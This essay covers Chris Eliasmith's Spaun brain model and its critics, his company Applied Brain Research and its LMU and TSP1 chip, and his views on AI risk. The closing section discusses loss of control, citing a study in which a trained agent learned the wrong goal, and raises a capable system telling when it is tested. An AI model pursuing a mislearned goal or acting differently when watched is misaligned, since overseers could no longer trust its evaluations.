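It is much less clear whether Spaun is still the largest functional brain model in late 2026. Eliasmith said in March 2023 that he believed it still was, but nobody keeps an official ranking, and there is no agreed way to compare Spaun with a model that has more neurons but performs fewer tasks. It is safer to say that Spaun was the largest when it appeared.

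Eliasmith gives a figure of roughly 100 billion neurons for a human brain, about 16,000 times as many as the second Spaun has. In *Building a Behaving Brain*, he wrote that the original Spaun simulated about 20 of the roughly 1,000 areas usually identified in the brain.

### Objections and replies

The team calculated most of Spaun's connection weights instead of having the model learn them. The weights change only in the task with three options, where rewards strengthen or weaken some connections. The team said that a biologically plausible learning rule could produce the other weights too, but that calculating them was more efficient. They also argued that training a network from scratch avoids the harder problem of how a brain that already does many things learns something new without damaging the rest. Spaun does this in a small way, because learning which option is rewarded most doesn't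 harm its performance on other tasks.

This is a fair point about adult brains, but it leaves open how the calculated weights could have arisen. In the *Science* paper, Eliasmith and his colleagues concede that Spaun explains little about how such a system develops from birth.

A deeper criticism concerns what the designers put in by hand. In *Book Review*, a long blog post about *How to Build a Brain*, the reviewer had hoped to learn how a brain decides which concepts to represent and which to bind together. But Eliasmith had assigned random vectors to concepts and written the rules for solving each problem into the model, so the reviewer objected that "the really difficult parts" were "simply hardcoded". The reviewer also thought it implausible that the clean-up memory compares each noisy vector with every stored one. Eliasmith, the reviewer thought, gave too little credit to Tony Plate,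 who had earlier developed the convolution method for representing symbols.

Some of the post's criticism is mistaken. The reviewer, who admitted not having read *Neural Engineering*, asked how a "decoder neuron" could calculate its own errors, but the NEF has no decoder neurons. The complaint about hand-written rules is much stronger. Spaun does infer the rule in a Raven-like problem from the examples, but its designers built it to look for a rule that takes each item to the next, and for people, realising that they should look for such a rule is a good part of the difficulty.

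Spaun also can't learn a completely new task, as the team had said and New Atlas pointed out when the model appeared. Eliasmith replies that its parts aren't specific to particular tasks. The same working memory serves list recall, counting and questions, so adding some new tasks is straightforward. Instruction-following makes the second version more flexible, because a user can combine known operations in ways the designers never listed. But the user still has to choose from a fixed vocabulary, a restriction that a child learning a new game doesn't have.

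Other neuroscientists would start with the biology of individual neurons. The Blue Brain Project, for example, reproduced the shapes and connections of about a million neurons in much greater detail than Spaun does. Eliasmith's neurons are simple, and the NEF leaves out much of their chemistry. *From Brain Models to Robotic Embodied Cognition* treats this simplicity as an advantage for people building robots, but that may not satisfy neuroscientists.

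Eliasmith has two answers. The first is that simple neurons make a large model practical to run, and his group has put more detailed cells into small parts of Spaun. The second is that detail alone hasn't produced cognition, and Bekolay and his co-authors, including Eliasmith, wrote that perhaps it never would. In his 2023 talk, Eliasmith added that brains control bodies, so a more complicated model should also be better at control.

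Eliasmith is right that detail can't replace a theory of what the brain is doing. But some details may matter to the theory, and a modeller who leaves them out can't discover which ones. In the *Science* paper, for instance, Eliasmith and his colleagues acknowledge that the variability of Spaun's spiking doesn't always match that of real neurons.

### What a working model is evidence for

Spaun shows that a network of spiking neurons, arranged roughly like parts of the brain, can perform all eight tasks without anyone rewiring it between tasks. Before 2012, a sceptic could reasonably have doubted this. Spaun is much weaker evidence that people do the tasks in the same way, because a model based on a different theory of list memory might also have worked.

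The evidence is better where Spaun matches data that its designers didn't tune it to match. Four parameters govern the timing of its responses, and the team took all four from measurements of how long neurotransmitters' effects last. With these values, the model reproduced human reaction times for counting, and the way they become more variable as people count further. In *How to build large, multi-scale, functional brain models*, Eliasmith (2014) argues that such a model is valuable mainly because researchers can check it against spikes, reaction times and errors at once. These combined checks make a wrong model harder to defend than if it predicted only errors.

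These checks still don't distinguish the SPA from rival theories. A more direct test would record from many neurons while an animal remembers an ordered list, and check whether convolution predicts the neurons' activity better than other ways of binding items to positions. In 2014, more than a year after Spaun appeared, Bekolay, Eliasmith and their co-authors wrote that the NEF "has not yet gathered significant empirical support", partly because large models were so hard to build and run. They had rewritten Nengo to make this easier, and on suitable hardware the new version ran a benchmark on the scale of Spaun 50 times faster than the old one.

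## The company, its chips and his public statements on AI

The tools behind Spaun also became the basis of a business. In 2011 Peter Suma, an entrepreneur who had funded and advised early AI companies, went to see Eliasmith at Waterloo. Suma told Borthwick (2019), in *University spin-off startup Applied Brain Research finds success commercializing deep science*, that he had suspected intelligence needed several networks working together, as they do in the brain. Spaun, which was published the following year, worked that way. Suma took a master's degree under Eliasmith and wrote his thesis on classifier circuits made of spiking neurons.

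The two launched Applied Brain Research (ABR) in 2014 with Terry Stewart, Daniel Rasmussen, Travis DeWolf, Trevor Bekolay and Xuan Choo, according to the University of Waterloo's *Building a brain*. All five had worked on Spaun, so the founders included all but one of the people who wrote the *Science* paper. In an interview with SemiWiki at the start of 2023, Eliasmith and Suma said ABR had been doing research projects for clients since 2012, which suggests the work began before the formal launch. They named the US Department of Defense, Intel, BMW, Google, Sony and BP among the clients.

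Eliasmith was chief science officer and co-chief executive when the World Economic Forum named ABR a Technology Pioneer in 2018, according to Technology Networks' *Applied Brain Research Inc. Awarded as Technology Pioneer by World Economic Forum*. He and Suma were still running the company together in November 2019, when it had 16 employees, and in early 2023. Kevin Conley, a former executive at the memory-chip maker SanDisk, then became chief executive by May 2024, when DIGITIMES quoted him in that role. Utmel's *Semiconductor Veteran Kevin Conley Takes Helm as CEO of Applied Brain Research*, an undated copy of the announcement, describes Eliasmith as interim chief executive before Conley, so Suma had presumably already left the joint post. Eliasmith became chief technology officer and still had that title at the CES electronics show in January 2026.

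At first ABR mostly sold software and expertise. It adapted Nengo to run on Intel's Loihi and other neuromorphic chips, whose design is inspired by neurons. Spiking saves power on these chips because the artificial neurons send no signals much of the time and, as Eliasmith put it, moving data around is "one of the most expensive things to do". ABR later designed its own chip around the Legendre Memory Unit (LMU), an invention from his lab.

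### A short memory for signals

A speech recogniser needs a memory because recognising a sound often depends on the sounds just before it. A microphone might take 16,000 samples a second, so the LMU stores a summary of the recent signal instead of every sample. It treats that stretch of signal as a curve and describes the curve as a sum of standard shapes called Legendre polynomials. The first shape is a flat line, the second a slope and the third a bowl, and each later one has one more bend. The memory holds only the coefficients, which are the amounts of each shape in the sum.

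The window of time keeps sliding forward, so the coefficients have to keep changing. They follow the equation

θ dm/dt = Am + Bu

where u is the signal now, m is the list of coefficients and θ is the length of the window. A and B are fixed numbers that come from the mathematics of the polynomials. This is the same kind of control equation that the NEF turns into connections between neurons. With only two coefficients it becomes

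θ dm₀/dt = −m₀ − m₁ + u

θ dm₁/dt = 3m₀ − 3m₁ − 3u

Suppose the window is one second long and the signal has risen steadily from 4 to 5. Then m₀, the average, is 4.5, and m₁, the slope term, is −0.5 (negative because the window runs backwards from the present). To recover the signal at a fraction s of the way back, the network computes m₀ + m₁(2s − 1), which gives 5 for now and 4 for a second ago. Two coefficients are enough for a straight line, but a wavier signal needs more, and with too few the memory loses the fast detail. In a full network, training determines what goes into the memory and what later layers do with the coefficients, while A and B usually stay fixed.

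Aaron Voelker, Ivana Kajić and Eliasmith introduced the LMU in *Legendre Memory Units*, a paper for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in December 2019. In one test, a network received the 784 pixels of a handwritten digit one at a time, in scrambled order, and then had to identify the digit. The LMU got 97.15% right, which beat earlier recurrent networks (networks that feed their activity back into themselves), though newer models have since done better.

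Eliasmith and Suma told SemiWiki that the LMU emulates the brain's "time cells", neurons that fire at particular moments in a sequence. The comparison may be useful to neuroscientists, but the LMU's equation approximates a pure time delay and would do so just as well if time cells turned out to work differently.

### The TSP1

In that interview the two men promised a family of "time series processors", with the first ready by the first quarter of 2024. They said one would handle a whole spoken conversation on less than 50 milliwatts, without an internet connection. Applied Brain Research (ABR) demonstrated the speech technology in September 2024 and named the coming chip the TSP1 in its press release, *ABR demonstrates the world's first single chip solution* (2024). In November 2025 ABR pointed to a recent EE Times report on its "first silicon", the first physical chips back from the factory.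 If nobody had working chips before that autumn, the 2024 demonstration must have used other hardware, and the project was more than a year late.

By then, ABR had raised over US$3.6 million. In January 2026 it closed a seed round (an early sale of shares to investors) led by the Canadian firm Two Small Fish Ventures, according to Semicon Leaders Asia's *Applied Brain Research Closes Oversubscribed Seed Funding Round* (2026). Eva Lau, a co-founder of Two Small Fish, joined ABR's board.

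The chip uses less than 35 milliwatts to recognise speech and less than 35 to produce it, according to *TSP1*, a page in the chip directory neural-loop. A smartwatch battery holds roughly one watt-hour, enough to power a 35-milliwatt chip for about 28 hours if nothing else drew on it. The chip has room for 10 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) at 8 bits each, or 20 million at 4 bits. The founders' phrase "cloud-sized" models therefore seems overstated, since the version of ChatGPT that Eliasmith discussed in 2023 had 175 billion parameters.

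The power and performance figures all seem to come from ABR. They include the milliwatt figures and the claims in the SemiWiki interview that ABR's signal-processing chip typically cuts power use by a factor of 100, and delay and cost by a factor of 10, compared with equivalent general-purpose processors. Eliasmith is a co-founder and director of ABR, so he has a stake in customers believing these figures. A useful independent test would measure the whole device in a noisy room and report its errors along with its power use. No such test of the TSP1 has turned up.

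The claim to be first also depends on the wording. MIT's *Speech Recognizer And Voice Activity Detector* describes a research chip that recognised a vocabulary of 145,000 words on 7.78 milliwatts. That chip relied on external memory, whereas ABR claims the first self-contained one, so the two power figures aren't directly comparable. The general approach has better outside support. The LMU is an early example of a state-space model, a network built around an equation like the one above. Michigan Engineering's *A hardware-software co-design to efficiently run AI on edge devices* (2026) describes university researchers who ran such a model on experimental brain-inspired hardware, with less delay and power use than on conventional digital chips.

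### "On the eve of artificial minds"

Eliasmith was commenting publicly on AI by February 2015, the year after he co-founded the company. In *2 Minutes with Chris Eliasmith* (2015), an NSERC video for the Polanyi Award, he said that models like Spaun sometimes yield abilities that don't come naturally to computers. He added that once engineers put those abilities into machines, people would have to decide which machines they wanted to build and what to do if machines took over many jobs.

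In a 2015 book chapter, *On the Eve of Artificial Minds*, Eliasmith predicted that machines would reach human-level intelligence and physical ability in about fifty years. He gave three reasons: better theories of how brains work, neuromorphic chips and unprecedented funding. The European Union and the United States had each announced brain research programmes worth about a billion, and Google had just bought DeepMind for $400 million. He listed his own company among the start-ups in the field.

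He assumed that the number of neurons a computer can simulate in real time would double every eighteen months, or grow tenfold every five years. A chip at Stanford could already simulate up to a million neurons, and a human brain has about 100 billion. At his rate, closing that gap would take 25 years, half the time his prediction allowed. Real neurons are more complicated than simulated ones, though. He also expected trouble with robots, whose motors were slower and less efficient than muscles and whose senses of touch and limb position were poor. He thought the prediction's weakest assumption was that researchers could solve the hard problems of combining many abilities in one system. There might also be further surprises in biology, for instance that glial cells, the brain's non-neuronal cells, do important computing.

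Eliasmith expected people to judge whether a machine has a mind by behaviour, theory and resemblance to familiar minds, though the chapter doesn't define a mind. He thought that machines with convincing minds would change some philosophical debates. Many philosophers believe that no amount of knowledge about the brain could explain why experience feels like anything. He suspected this would seem as odd as denying that biochemistry explains life, once people could question a machine about its experiences and inspect everything inside it. This is a prediction about what people will find plausible, and it gives no new reason to change their minds to philosophers who think the machine's reports leave the question open.

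He thought other problems would get harder. A machine that can understand its place in the world may also be able to suffer, and the fact that people built it is no reason to dismiss its suffering. He imagined a robot designed to find its greatest fulfilment in serving people. A human who claims to want servitude might be mistaken about himself, but the robot's designers would know that it had this goal. He thought that for any explanation of why slavery is wrong, engineers could probably design a mind that the explanation didn't cover.

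He was less worried about controlling AI. He expected machines to improve gradually, without a sudden "singularity" in which they surpassed people at everything, so society would have time to decide what to permit. He also thought people would be better able to specify good behaviour in machines than in each other. He wrote that the greatest challenges might come from inequality, if the wealthy alone had access to the more intelligent machines.

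### Hill's objections

The philosopher Daniela Hill replied in the same volume with *Future Games*. Hill granted that Eliasmith hadn't meant to offer a formal argument, but reconstructed one to expose his assumptions. Its premises are that technology alone isn't enough to build a brain-like agent, and that any such agent would need both technology and brain-inspired design. Its conclusion is that the two together are enough. Hill called this circular and said that it confuses necessary conditions with sufficient ones.

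Eliasmith answered, correctly, that the argument Hill had written down was invalid but not circular. He offered a valid replacement: if researchers have a good theory and the technology to implement it, they can build a minded agent; they will have both within fifty years; so they will be able to build one. But Hill's objection still applies to the first premise, since she doubted that theories of the brain and better machines would be enough to produce a mind. Eliasmith also said that he had never intended a proof, only considerations that made the conclusion likely. The chapter fits that description, so its forecast depends on how well he read the trends.

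Hill also objected that he had given no test for having a mind. By his standard, she wrote, anything that produced a "robust social hallucination" in observers would count, which seemed close to behaviourism. Eliasmith, who had spent his career studying what happens inside the head, was somewhat alarmed to be called a behaviourist. He distinguished how people *will* judge machines, which he thought would depend largely on behaviour, from how they *ought* to judge them. This distinction answers the charge of behaviourism but does not provide the test Hill asked for.

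She warned that trouble could come well before anyone built a full artificial mind. One machine might have only some human abilities. She thought the contented servant was such a case, because it lacked the will to shape its own life. Another might combine biological and artificial parts, like an animal controlled by a chip. She wanted researchers to decide beforehand what they should not create, such as a system able to suffer or one that could develop itself beyond human control.

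### "Willful negligence" and the size of a brain

Eliasmith discussed loss of control more directly in *Chris Eliasmith Talks Reverse Engineering the Brain, Dangerous AI*, an interview with the technology site Futurism. Araya asked him where the race to build general AI might lead. The interview is undated, but about 2016 is a reasonable guess, because Eliasmith mentions Finland's lead in "exploring" a basic income, which Finland began studying in 2015 and tried out in 2017 and 2018.

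Eliasmith said he "absolutely" had concerns, as did nearly everyone in the AI race. He compared AI to nuclear research, which has good uses to support and bad ones to outlaw. He thought the idea that AI would do whatever it wanted got too much attention, because "it would take an awful lot of willful negligence to let that happen", though he agreed it could be dangerous. He was more worried about robots that choose whom to shoot, and most of all about AI widening the gap between rich and poor. He suspected that more countries would have to consider a basic income. He didn't think autonomy was always bad, because letting a computer drive a one-ton vehicle might kill fewer people than letting humans do it.

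In September 2019 he spoke with Joseph Carlsmith of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy about how much computing power it would take to match a human brain. According to Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Chris Eliasmith, September 25, 2019* (2019), he thought that neurons about as detailed as Spaun's would be enough if there were as many of them as in a brain. His models had already reproduced many kinds of behaviour and neural data, which would be less likely if the brain depended on mechanisms he had left out. He expected the main addition to be some extra processing in the dendrites, the branches that receive a neuron's inputs, which might double the computing power needed. He acknowledged that researchers were very far from being able to test any of this at full scale.

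The notes give no total, but a rough one can be worked out from them. Nearly all the computation happens at the synapses, the connections between neurons, because there are thousands of times more synapses than neurons. If a brain has 100 trillion synapses, a common estimate, and each handles one spike a second with two arithmetic operations, the total is 200 trillion operations a second. A single leading AI chip can do more than that. Learning could make the total much larger. Eliasmith's usual learning rule takes three to five operations per synapse for each update, and his simulations advance in steps of a millisecond. At four operations per update, updating every synapse at every step would take 2,000 times as many operations as passing the spikes along.

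### His forecast in 2026

Eliasmith has kept talking about AI since then. In April 2023 he spoke for nearly two hours about language models, consciousness and the future of human-machine interaction on the Machine Learning Street Talk podcast episode *Unlocking the Brain's Mysteries* (2023). In December 2025 Sunny Bains of University College London interviewed him about the NEF and the SPA for the EE Times podcast *An Architecture for Building Brains from Top to Bottom?* (2025). A month later, he talked about low-power voice interfaces at CES. No statement of his on AI risk from 2023 or later has turned up, though he may have discussed it in these recordings. He may no longer hold the view he gave Futurism about ten years ago.

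His fifty-year forecast has almost forty years left. Its intellectual part now looks cautious, since the strongest AI systems of late 2026 write large programs and prove theorems that mathematicians had been unable to prove. But the forecast also required a body with human-like skill, which a language model doesn't have.

The premise behind the forecast has held up less well. Eliasmith called brain-based methods the "difference that makes a difference". As in 2003, he doubted that training a large enough network would be enough, and he thought critics who said mountains of data weren't sufficient were "probably correct". But developers built the leading systems by training large networks on mountains of data, and they run them on conventional digital chips without spiking neurons. Eliasmith did expect deep learning to matter, but only as one of several methods. Efficiency is now the stronger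 reason to borrow from the brain, and it is what ABR sells. A guest who applies neuroscience to AI gives the same reason in Microsoft's podcast *Will machines ever be intelligent?*

This also matters for his view of control. Eliasmith's group chose what each part of Spaun would compute and calculated most of its connections, so someone who builds such models would naturally expect designers to specify how a machine behaves. But developers of a large trained network don't write the rules inside it. They reward good results and then have to find out what the network learned.

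People who fear losing control of AI argue that it could happen even if everyone is careful. Lauro Langosco and colleagues gave a small example in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They trained a program to play a video game that rewarded it for reaching a coin, which was always at the far end of the level. When they moved the coin, the program often ran past it to the end. The reward had been correct and the program had played well throughout training, but it had learned the wrong goal. In a much more capable system, such a mistake might be harder to notice and undo, especially if the system could tell when it was being tested.

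Eliasmith could answer that releasing a powerful system without understanding its goals *is* negligence. His claim would then hold, but it would be much less reassuring, because developers can't yet reliably identify a large network's goals, and each has a reason to release its system before a competitor does. His comparison with nuclear research also assumes that people can tell dangerous applications from safe ones beforehand, but the program that ran past the coin had looked safe.
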